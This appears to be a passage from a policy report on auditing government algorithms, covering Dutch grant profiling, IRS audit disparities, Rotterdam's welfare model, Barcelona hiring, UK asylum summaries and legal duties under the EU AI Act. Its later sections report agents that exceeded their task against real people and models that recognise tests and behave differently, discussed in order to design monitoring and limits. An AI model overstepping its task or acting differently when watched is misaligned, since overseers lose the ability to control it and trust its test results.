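6. Put each student from the test group in the most similar cluster, and check whether the share at high risk differs from that among all other students by more than chance would explain.

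The test group is necessary because a search for differences will always find some. In 1,000 simulated datasets without any bias, the clusters still differed substantially in the data used to form them, but the differences disappeared in the test group. The test also becomes stricter as the number of clusters grows. With three clusters, a difference counts at the usual 5% level only if chance would produce one that large less than 1.7% of the time.

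The method found three clusters, all of which passed the test. Holstege and colleagues then used the statistics office's totals to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

| Typical students | Number | High risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At university, often far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| More often in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
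| More often on vocational courses, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster with the most high-risk students also had the largest share of students with a non-European background. Data from 2019 showed a similar pattern. In one cluster, 46% of students were at high risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background, compared with 17% and an estimated 14% in another.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the disparate impact ratio. Assuming that origin made no difference to the score within each cluster, about 28% of the students with a non-European background were at high risk in 2014, compared with 18% of the others. That is a ratio of 1.5, well above 1.25. The true ratio may have been higher, because origin and score were probably linked within the clusters too.

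The match with the known result is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the method grouped students by the same three characteristics that determined their scores. It was almost bound to find that vocational students living near home scored high, which anyone could have seen in the scoring rules. The link to origin came only from the statistics office's totals. Even in the most affected cluster, only 41% of students had a non-European background, so an auditor without those totals might have seen a problem for vocational students and missed the ethnic one.

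Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for experts and accept that it can't prove unlawful discrimination. Several of them worked for Algorithm Audit, which publishes the tool. It should be more useful for a model with hundreds of inputs, where nobody can tell from the rules who will get a high score.

Neither audit could establish much about accuracy because DUO had checked only 3,179 of the students in the two years studied. The auditors therefore compared who got high scores, not how often those scores were right.

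### Estimating race in American tax audits

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), doesn't record taxpayers' race either, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated it in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. Their team, which included IRS and Treasury economists, had data on 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 tax audits.

They calculated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose 12% of the population is Black, so the odds are 0.12 to 0.88, or 0.136. If a woman's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, her surname twice as common and her neighbourhood four times as common, the odds rise to 0.136 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 3.3, a probability of about 77%. This calculation assumes that first name, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people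 of the same race. That isn't quite true, but the estimates broadly agreed with the self-reported race of voters in North Carolina.

A probability is not the same as knowing someone's race, and using it carelessly distorts the result. Suppose the IRS audits 3% of Black taxpayers and 1% of others, a gap of 2 percentage points. In one neighbourhood 80% of people are Black, and in another of the same size 20% are. The audit rates in the two neighbourhoods will be 2.6% and 1.4%. An analyst could now estimate the gap in two ways:

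- **Weighting.** The analyst counts everyone in the first neighbourhood as 80% Black and everyone in the second as 20% Black. The estimated audit rates are 2.36% for Black taxpayers and 1.64% for others, a gap of only 0.72 points, because each estimate mixes the two groups.
- **Regression.** The analyst divides the difference between the neighbourhoods' audit rates by the difference in their shares of Black residents. This gives (2.6 − 1.4) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 2 points, which is correct here. It would be too high if the first neighbourhood also had more audits for another reason, such as low incomes.

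Elzayn and colleagues showed that the true gap lies between the two estimates if certain conditions hold, and they checked those conditions with the North Carolina data. The audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than for other taxpayers, while the overall rate was 0.54%. Black taxpayers were therefore 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited.

Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. Fortune (2024) reported that Black taxpayers made 21% of these claims but faced 43% of the audits concerning the credit. The IRS usually holds back the refund during such an audit, and people who don't reply generally lose the credit.

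### What the random audits added

The gap alone could not show whether Black claimants owed more unpaid tax. The IRS normally learns how much tax people have underpaid only if it chooses to audit them, which is the selective labels problem. But it also audits some taxpayers at random for research. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these random audits from 2010 to 2014 and estimated that the IRS was more likely to audit Black claimants than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

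The random audits also let researchers simulate other ways to choose whom to audit. If the IRS looked for wrongly claimed credits, it would audit Black claimants more often than others. If it audited the same number of claimants but looked for the most unpaid tax of any kind, it would audit Black claimants less often. People who hid business income owed the largest sums, and they were disproportionately not Black. Auditing them costs more because their returns are more complicated, but it also recovers more tax.

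The IRS's aim of finding wrongly claimed credits therefore explains much of the gap. Its prediction model probably widened the gap, since the difference in audits was larger than the difference in wrong claims. Missing data is one likely reason. The IRS checks a claim for a child against birth records, and the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) explains that these records are more often incomplete for Black taxpayers, especially unmarried parents. The IRS keeps its selection method confidential, so the published simulations only approximate it.

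The IRS's own performance figures would not have shown any of this. According to *Tax Enforcement*, a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), the IRS mainly judged its selection system by the share of audits that led to no change in the tax return. That share can be low even when one group is audited far more than another.

### What the IRS did next

The IRS acknowledged the disparity in May 2023. It introduced a new scoring model for returns processed in 2024 and greatly reduced the number of audits of people who claimed the credit. It also filled many gaps in its records of parents, although its data on Black and Hispanic fathers remained less complete than its data on white fathers. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the agency's inspector general, describes two further machine-learning pilots. One is designed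 to compete with the existing selection system. The other looks for false business expenses, to test whether doing so would reduce the disparity.

By May 2025 the IRS had not set a goal for reducing the disparity. It planned to compare future results with the published gap, and it agreed to check the demographics of the taxpayers it audits every year. It had already done an initial analysis of the new model but thought it should not report findings until most of the audits had closed.

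The IRS can make the main comparison, of selection rates by estimated race, as soon as it has chosen the returns. If the new model still selected Black claimants three times as often, the IRS could find out before it sent any letters or held back any refunds.

### Testing Rotterdam's welfare model

An auditor who has the model can test it without waiting for new cases. In Rotterdam, journalists obtained the machine-learning model that the city had built with the consulting firm Accenture and used from 2017 to 2021 to choose welfare recipients for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model calculated a risk score from 315 inputs, including gender, age, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' subjective assessments. The city selected about 1,000 of some 30,000 recipients a year.

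A tester who has the model file can change one input in a person's record and see how the score changes. If the score rises when the record says that the person speaks poor Dutch, the model treats language as a sign of risk, and language can be a proxy for ethnicity. The test is quick, and its result doesn't depend on which people the city investigated in the past.

Changing one detail of a record at a time has a weakness, because real people differ in many ways at once. If a tester changes only the gender on the record of a single father with three children, the new record may describe a kind of person who is much more or less common in the city. Testers also need realistic records to find out how many people a bias affects. The journalists had such records because they could run the model on anonymised data about the city's residents (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). In their article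 on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, the journalists report that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender and was also inaccurate.

Few outsiders get such access. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) reports that the journalists spent nearly two years sending requests to governments across Europe, and only Rotterdam gave them a model file. The city could have run these tests itself at any time, but according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

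### Barcelona: equal overall, unequal in parts

Rotterdam's journalists tested a model, but in many agencies software and staff produce the result together. *Applied and Filtered* audits the hiring process at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which finds candidates for employers. An employer sends a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who chooses search terms and enters them in TalentClue, a commercial platform. The platform returns a list of candidates, the analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer decides whom to hire. The audit covers these seven stages and about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

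Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An audit limited to this comparison would have found nothing wrong, and *Applied and Filtered* describes the hiring audits that New York City requires as limited in this way. But the shares of candidates who reached a shortlist differed by type of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
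|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary from €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did about as well as men for the lowest-paid and part-time jobs and worse for the others. The middle salary group fails the 0.8 benchmark and the highest one passes, although their results are similar and both gaps are statistically significant. An agency that investigated only the failures would overlook the women who applied for the best-paid jobs.

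These differences do not prove discrimination. The data didn't include candidates' skills or experience, and 24% of the records lacked gender. The significance tests also treat each pairing as separate, although the same candidate can appear in many, so the results are less certain than you would expect from the very large number of entries.

The results for non-binary candidates are much less certain, because they account for only 285 entries. Analysts shortlisted 10 of them (3.5%), compared with the roughly 34 they would have shortlisted at the rate for men. The audit rightly calls this finding indicative. It also reports that the agency forwarded none of them to employers, but equal treatment would have led to only one or two being forwarded, since the rate for all Spanish candidates was about 0.5%.

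The gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates also changed over time, falling from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Part of this fall is arithmetic, because the rates for both groups halved, from about 18% to 9%, and a gap in percentage points usually shrinks when the rates do. But if the groups were of similar size, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher also rose, from roughly 0.7 to almost 0.9. Nobody knows why the ratio rose, since the agency did not retrain a model or take any other documented step to improve fairness. An audit of only 2017 or only 2022 would have missed the change.

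The auditor could not tell whether the gaps came from the candidates, the platform or the analysts. The provider withheld TalentClue's matching logic and any fairness tests it had done from both the agency and the auditor. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency did not record whether they did so or which search terms they chose. The agency could start recording both now, but access to the matching logic is harder to get once a contract is signed, so public bodies should demand it when they buy the software.

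*Applied and Filtered* argues that audits of whole processes find problems that simpler audits miss, and that agencies need continuous evaluation. The evidence for the audit method comes from its developer, Eticas, where the paper's author, Gemma Galdón-Clavell, works. However, the contrast between the overall result and the results by job type doesn't depend on the method, and anyone with the agency's data could reproduce it with a spreadsheet.

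### May an agency use data on ethnicity to look for bias?

Barcelona Activa could compare women and men because EU law doesn't treat gender as especially sensitive data. But the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, which an agency needs to test for discrimination on these grounds. The original AI Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. An agency that bought a system from a company could not rely on this exception, even if the bias arose from how its own staff used the software.

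The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the exception in July 2026. A new Article 4a of the AI Act also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and both providers and deployers of other AI systems. They may use sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must meet six conditions:

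- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect people's identities.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed the data.

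The European Commission had proposed the weaker condition that the data be "necessary". Parliament and the member states restored the word "strictly" (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), as the EU's data protection bodies had recommended.

The new article removes a legal obstacle but doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias, so an agency may still do nothing. Some of the article's conditions are also poorly suited to monitoring. If an agency deletes the data after correcting a bias, it has to collect them again to find out whether the bias has returned. If no other party may see the data, an outside auditor may have to send its tests to the agency and receive only totals, as the journalists did in Amsterdam.

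The article might not have helped DUO, because a score that people wrote by hand probably falls outside the AI Act. An agency that can manage with anonymous totals, as DUO did, would also struggle to show that it strictly needs each student's origin.

Using totals where possible also seems right because caseworkers can't misuse ethnicity data if a statistics office keeps it and gives the agency only totals. Dutch tax officials used lists of people's nationalities to choose whom to investigate, so citizens have good reason not to want a benefits agency to record their ethnicity, even for a fairness test. But totals are too coarse for some questions. To compare hit rates by origin, an agency would have to send the office the results of its investigations, and the office might have to withhold the answer for small groups.

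### Can a fair score serve the wrong aim?

All these methods compare groups, and critics object that a system can treat groups equally while doing something it shouldn't do at all. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted what each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. A better measure of need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs well, so an auditor who checked only its accuracy might have approved it.

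Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors in every important audit to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. They warn that an audit that leaves out these questions can make a political choice look like a technical result.

The objection is strong against audits that only compare selection rates. If the Dutch childcare benefits office had flagged every nationality equally often, an auditor could have certified the selection as fair while the all-or-nothing rule drove families of every origin into debt.

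This objection is weaker against audits that test the system's aim, as the American tax study did. Elzayn and colleagues compared the IRS's aim of finding wrongly claimed credits with the alternative of finding the most unpaid tax, and showed how each would affect Black taxpayers, costs and revenue. They could do this only because they had data from random audits.

There is also a good argument for limiting the auditor's role, since voters elect politicians, not auditors, to decide whether the state should pursue benefit errors or hidden business income. The four questions have no pass mark either, so an agency could answer them all without committing to anything. An auditor can leave the choice of aim to politicians and still be useful by reporting how the chosen aim burdens each group and how the nearest alternative would, so that politicians who keep the original aim at least do so openly.

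### Which audits came in time?

| System | When the results came | Who had already been affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch student grant checks | From 2023, after the minister suspended the profile | Students over 11 years |
| US tax audits | January 2023, using returns for 2014 | Taxpayers in all the years studied, 2010 to 2018 |
| Rotterdam's welfare model | 2021 (external auditors) and 2023 (journalists) | Recipients investigated since 2017 |
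| Barcelona's job placement | 2026, using data up to 2022 | Candidates over at least five years |

All of these audits came after people had been affected, and only two seem to have led to changes that could protect others. The IRS changed its selection after the tax study. Rotterdam paused its model in 2021 after external auditors criticised it, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund article, and the journalists' more thorough test came two years later. An agency can also look for discrimination before anyone is investigated, as Amsterdam did when it tested Smart Check for bias during a shadow run.

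Some of the later audits could have been done just as early. Barcelona's auditor needed records of real shortlists, but a tester can vary the inputs of a model like Rotterdam's as soon as it is finished. DUO's system would have been even easier to audit early. Its scoring rules determined in advance which students would count as high risk, and DUO could have obtained totals for existing grant recipients from the statistics office in 2012, before it used the score to investigate anyone.

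## What changes when the system is a language model or an agent?

A language model writes text instead of calculating a score. An agent is a language model that can also act through other software, for example by opening a record, sending a letter or changing a payment. Either can be a public decision system, because what it writes or does can influence an official's decision about a person.

| Use | Example | A fault that is easy to miss |
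|---|---|---|
| Summarising case files | Asylum interviews in Britain | The summary leaves out a fact that supports the claim |
| Answering citizens | GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot | An eligible person reads that they can't apply |
| Drafting decisions | Unemployment appeals in Nevada, a project from 2024 | The reasons don't match the evidence |
| Acting through software | An agent that updates benefit records | The agent changes the wrong person's record |

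Some agencies have published evaluations of language models. When the British government first tested GOV.UK Chat, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but the government judged that the answers were not accurate enough for an official website. In 2024, Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, compared a model's summaries with those of its staff. Assessors who had not been told that some summaries came from a model gave the staff 81% of the possible points and the model 47%. Today's models are far better than the one ASIC used, so the scores are out of date, but other agencies could still copy the method.

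### Why counting flags no longer works

A summary doesn't flag anyone, and nobody can tell whether it is right without comparing it with the original.

Text is also less stable than a score. A language model usually chooses its words partly by chance, so the same interview can produce two different summaries, and a single test can easily miss a fault that appears in one run out of ten. The supplier may also replace the model with a version that writes differently, even if the agency changes nothing.

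Omissions are the hardest faults to spot. Suppose an asylum seeker says that the police held her for two weeks in 2019 and for one night in 2021, and a language model's summary mentions only the second arrest. Every sentence in the summary is true, but an official who relies on it may conclude that the police had little interest in her, and neither of them will know that the longer detention was left out.

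A computer can still count some useful things, such as the length of each summary or the number of names and dates in it that don't appear in the original. A sudden change in length may mean the supplier has changed the model. But these counts are much better at catching an invented date than a missing one, because even a good summary leaves out most of the original.

Official guidance gives agencies limited help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models. The review leaves out monitoring to keep its scope manageable. The British government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, tells departments to test AI tools before launch and check them regularly in use. It leaves departments to decide how many outputs to check and what failure rate is too high.

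### The British asylum pilot

The Home Office uses a language model to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in two decision-making units, chosen because they were available. Some officials used the summaries and others worked without them.

| | With summaries | Without summaries |
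|---|---|---|
| Officials, May to June 2024 | 60 | 15 |
| Officials, September to October 2024 | 45 | 15 |
| Cases they logged | 334 | 95 |

Officials who had summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. These figures come from the officials' own logs.

Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before anyone used it. They removed 9% because of errors or missing information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. Only 26 of the 60 users answered a survey after the first period. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Another question found that 23% (six people) were not fully confident in it. Some users saved little time because the summary didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from.

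The Home Office concluded that the tool did not affect the quality of decisions, because reviewers had approved similar shares of a sample from each group. The evaluation doesn't give the sample size. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases and approved about half, they could have reliably detected only a difference of about 16 percentage points or more.

The quality scores are also doubtful. In an official inspection report, *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026) calculated that 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, while the Home Office put the figure at 62%. Inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. When senior caseworkers checked the technical specialists' assessments of decisions, they found only 38% of the assessments satisfactory.

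The pilot also couldn't show what happens when an official reads a faulty summary, because the specialists had removed the summaries they recognised as faulty. The pilot was too small to compare outcomes for all groups of claimants. The time saving covers only the officials' reading, so it apparently leaves out the time specialists spent checking summaries.

### What happened after launch

The evaluation recommended continuous monitoring in the early stages of any rollout. The tool went into use on 27 April 2026. The next day, the minister responsible told Parliament that the approach to ongoing evaluation was still "being set out" (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

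Specialists had checked 203 live summaries by July, and 45 (22%) failed the first review. Summaries that fail or raise doubts go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. If the second reviewers were right, at least 30 of the 203 summaries (about 15%) were unfit for use.

| | Pilot | Live use |
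|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before use | 203 |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at the first review, at least 15% after the second |
| Could a summary fail just for missing information? | Yes | No |

The last row comes from replies to freedom of information requests, which Illingworth (2026) examined in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. Specialists now score whether a summary leaves out the most important facts, but a summary fails only if it is factually inconsistent or not useful for getting to know the case. Some summaries that passed may therefore lack a decisive fact. Even so, the tool has not necessarily got worse, because the reviewers may have been stricter than in the pilot or chosen difficult cases.

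As with HMRC's child benefit scheme, the rollout went ahead without an advance check that had protected people in the pilot.

*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, objects that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries. That percentage assumes about 70,000 cases over four months, but the tool was in use for only about three of those months, and the Home Office has not disclosed the real number of summaries. The percentage also matters less than it seems, because if specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the true failure rate at first review is probably between 17% and 28%, which is precise enough to justify action. However, the sample is too small to show whether the tool does worse for a minority of applicants. If 5% of the interviews were with torture survivors, the sample would include only about ten of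 them.

Staff reports gave almost no warning of bad summaries. Officials can report one to a dedicated inbox, but the inbox received only seven reports in four months. If the tool produced even 10,000 summaries in that time and 15% were unfit for use, there were about 1,500 bad ones.

### Does it matter if officials read the transcript anyway?

The Home Office's main defence is that the summary is only an aid. Officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, and routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document. If officials do read all the evidence, a bad summary should have little effect.

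Illingworth replies that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That is a little too strong, because someone who already knows what a case is about can read the transcript faster, and users in the pilot did describe the summary as a refresher. But officials are under pressure to read less. In Tuckett's survey of asylum decision-makers, 84% thought senior managers prioritised quantity of work over quality.

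The Home Office could settle this by giving officials transcripts from closed cases, with summaries that omit one decisive fact, and counting how many officials mention that fact in their decisions. If nearly all of them do, the defence holds, but if many don't, the summaries need the same scrutiny as decisions.

Claimants could help check the summaries too, since they know what they said. They can correct the record of the interview, but the Home Office doesn't tell them about the summary or show it to them. Doing so would take time and require translation, and some claimants would dispute the emphasis rather than the facts. Even so, asking a random sample of claimants to check their summaries would probably reveal omissions that a specialist with a marking form misses.

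Outsiders can't check much of this. In June 2026 the information regulator's decision *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026) upheld the Home Office's refusal to release more about how it evaluated the pilot. The Home Office has said it regularly monitors its tools and will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office has stopped testing a second tool, which searches for and summarises policy information on claimants' countries.

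Pausing the summaries would be unusually easy, because officials can go back to reading the transcript without them. Based on the pilot's figures, this would add about 380 hours of work for every 1,000 cases. Some claimants would wait longer, but a wrong refusal could send somebody back to danger. The Home Office could therefore set a strict stop rule, such as pausing the summaries if more than 5% of a monthly random sample lack a decisive fact.

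### Testing the text

To catch faults before a new version goes live, an agency can keep a fixed set of old cases and rerun them after every change to the model, the instructions or the documents the model searches. For asylum summaries, it could proceed as follows:

1. Choose 100 past interviews, including rare and complicated ones.
2. Ask two experts to list the decisive facts in each, before they see any summary.
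3. Have the model summarise each interview ten times, because its output varies.
4. Count how often each fact is missing.
5. Compare the result with that of the version in use.

If the current version omits 3% of the facts and the new one 8%, the agency should keep the current version. It can do so only if the contract requires the supplier to give notice of a change and keep the old version available. The British asylum tools run on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the Home Office will probably have to replace it eventually. A newer model may well write better summaries, but the pilot's results would no longer apply.

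A fixed set of test cases becomes less useful if staff adjust the instructions until the tool passes those cases. The agency should keep some cases hidden from the people who adjust the tool, and add new ones whenever it finds a fault in live use.

Testers can reveal discrimination by having a language model summarize two copies of a file that differ only in, say, gender, and comparing the summaries. This is similar to changing one input in a scoring model like Rotterdam's. Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, did this in 2025 with the care records of 617 older people from an English council. Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more often and in stronger terms than women's, which could affect who gets care. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference, so a council that switches models should repeat the test.

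One pair is weak evidence because two summaries of the same file also differ, so the tester has to run each version many times. If 18 of 20 summaries of the man's file mention his depression and only 10 of 20 do for the woman's, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In asylum cases, the tester also has to choose carefully which characteristic to change. A claimant's nationality or religion can be the reason for the persecution, so changing either one should sometimes change the summary.

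Both tests use cases that somebody chose in advance, so the agency also needs experts to grade a random sample of live outputs, using a form that counts a serious omission as a failure. Two experts should grade some of the same summaries independently. If they often disagree, the agency has to improve the form or the experts' training before it can trust the failure rate.

### When another model does the grading

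A second language model can grade every summary, while experts can read only a few hundred a month. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that when GPT-4 judged which of two chatbot answers was better, its choice matched people's in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another. It also tended to choose longer answers.

A model that grades summaries is best suited to narrow questions it can answer from the source, such as whether the summary mentions an arrest that the transcript describes. It is less suited to judging whether a summary is fair to the claimant. An agency should avoid using the same model to write summaries and grade them, since it may miss the same things both times.

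The agency can check the grader by having it and the experts grade the same random sample of summaries, 400 in this hypothetical example.

| | Experts find a fault | Experts find no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model finds a fault | 30 | 18 |
| Model finds no fault | 10 | 342 |

The model catches 75% of the faulty summaries (30 of 40) and wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones (18 of 360). These rates are more informative than its 93% overall agreement with the experts, because a grader that passed every summary would reach 90%.

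The agency can use these two rates to correct the grader's results. If the grader fails 19% of all summaries the next month, the agency subtracts the 5% false-alarm rate and divides by the difference between the two rates: (0.19 − 0.05) ÷ (0.75 − 0.05) = 0.20. The true share of faulty summaries has risen from about 10% to about 20%. This works only while the grader's error rates stay the same, so experts have to repeat the comparison regularly and whenever either model changes.

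### Agents need limits on what they can do

A government agency using an AI agent has to monitor the agent's actions as well as its text. The log should record which documents the agent opened, which tools it used, what it changed, which version of the model was running and who approved each step. The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced AI. Its *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions and trigger automatic safeguards or human review, but warns that many of the techniques are new and poorly understood.

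A log helps to explain an error but doesn't prevent it. The agency therefore needs to decide which actions require approval before they take effect.

| Action | Control beforehand | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Open a record | Access only to the case at hand | Attempts to open other records |
| Send a routine reminder | None, but a daily limit | Sudden increases, complaints |
| Send a decision letter | An official approves it | Share of letters that officials change |
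| Reduce or stop a payment | An official approves it after reading the evidence | Share of approved changes that a second official would reverse |

Requiring officials to approve every action an agent takes would be expensive, and they would probably soon approve actions without reading them. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each approval takes three minutes, the agency needs 100 hours of staff time a day. If only 100 of those actions reduce or stop a payment, and only those need approval, the work takes five hours a day, which leaves officials time to read the evidence properly.

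An agent might propose to stop a benefit without opening the claimant's latest payslip, and even a careful official might not notice, because the proposal could still look complete. The approval screen should therefore list the documents in the file that the agent did not open. Santoro favours limits built in beforehand and wants suppliers to demonstrate those limits before winning a contract.

In 2026, the AI Security Institute found that agents it had given internet access for a cybersecurity test had exceeded their task in a small number of runs, taking sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began to monitor tests while they ran and reviewed how it designed them. These tests simulated attacks, so they don't show how often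 a benefits agent would go wrong, but they are a good reason to restrict an agent's access before relying on monitoring.

Agencies also have to watch for tools they never approved. Tuckett's inspectors found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters, and managers said they had dealt with these cases. Testing the official summariser would not have revealed this. An agency could find such use by checking which AI services staff open on work computers, or by surveying them anonymously.

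### When a model recognises a test

Tests before launch are useful only if the system behaves the same way afterwards. OpenAI has reported that its newer models can often recognise a test and may then behave differently than in ordinary use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of how such a model will behave in live use than they would be for an older fraud model, which applies the same formula to every case.

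The problem is probably less serious for a tool that only summarises transcripts than for an agent that can choose among many actions. Nobody has shown that the asylum summariser behaves differently when tested, and its higher failure rate in live use has simpler explanations. Still, no agency should give an agent more freedom just because it passed its tests.

Live observation avoids much of this problem. If the agency draws its random sample after the model has finished its work, the task contains no clue about which cases an expert will grade. The sample also includes the poorly translated interviews and incomplete files that test designers tend to leave out.

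Live observation is slow to reveal rare faults, and an agent's written explanation may not show why it acted. Developers often have one model review another's actions and written reasoning, but the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. A benefits agency should therefore base its most important alarms on its own records, such as the number of payments stopped each day, which don't depend on any model's account of what it did.

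An agency can also observe live cases and catch problems before they cause harm. It can grade the sampled summaries before sending out the decisions based on them, and it can hold an agent's payment changes overnight and check them if there is an unusual number. Claimants whose cases aren't sampled get no such protection until the agency notices a pattern and stops the tool.

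## What must an agency do by law when monitoring shows a risk?

What triggers an agency's legal duty to act determines whether it may keep a system running while it looks for the cause of a worrying pattern. Under the EU's AI Act, a public body must suspend a high-risk system once it has reason to expect an unacceptable risk, but a provider must report a serious incident only after one has happened. American federal agencies must switch off a high-impact system if they skipped a required safeguard, even if nobody has found a fault.

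### The EU's duty to suspend

Article 26(5) of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces in full, gives deployers of high-risk systems three duties:

- They must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions and, where relevant, pass what they learn to the provider.
- If they have reason to consider that using the system as instructed may make it present a risk, they must suspend it. They must also tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator, without undue delay.
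- If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The duty to suspend can apply before anyone is hurt. The legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79* takes its definition of "risk" from the EU's general product rules and applies it to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under those rules, a product presents a risk if it could do more harm than is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. The Act gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable.

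If an EU agency had the same results as DWP's advances model, which had a hit-rate ratio of 0.58 for older claimants, it could argue that a median delay of one day is acceptable. A regulator could reply that unjustified unequal treatment by age breaches a fundamental right however short the delay. If the agency had published a stop rule with a minimum ratio of 0.65, it would find it hard to deny that it had reason to see a risk, so its lawyers might advise against publishing such a rule.

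The wording also leaves gaps. It covers risks that arise when a deployer follows the provider's instructions. If an agency drops a safeguard that the provider prescribed, as HMRC dropped the payroll check from its pilot, it breaks a different paragraph of Article 26, and the duty to suspend doesn't clearly apply. An agency that builds its own system is also the provider, so it writes the instructions that guide its own monitoring, and its notice to the authority is the only one that goes outside the agency.

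Another problem is that Article 26(5) mentions only suspending the system, not a partial stop like the fictional agency's, which let staff keep reviewing flags while payments continued. An agency that can't process claims without its software may be slow to admit that it sees a risk.

Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. A disputed Robodebt debt would have taken at least six to eight months to reach a tribunal, so an agency that kept logs for only six months could delete the log of the disputed decision before the hearing.

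### What providers and regulators must do

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Some of this data may come from deployers. Providers must also have a written monitoring plan. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for this plan, but the 2026 amendments replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

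Incident reporting starts later. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

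Discriminatory flagging could be a serious incident even if every flagged person kept their money, because a breach of rights is enough to qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an "early warning system" for regulators. A report may help regulators protect the people who would be affected next, though it comes too late for those already affected.

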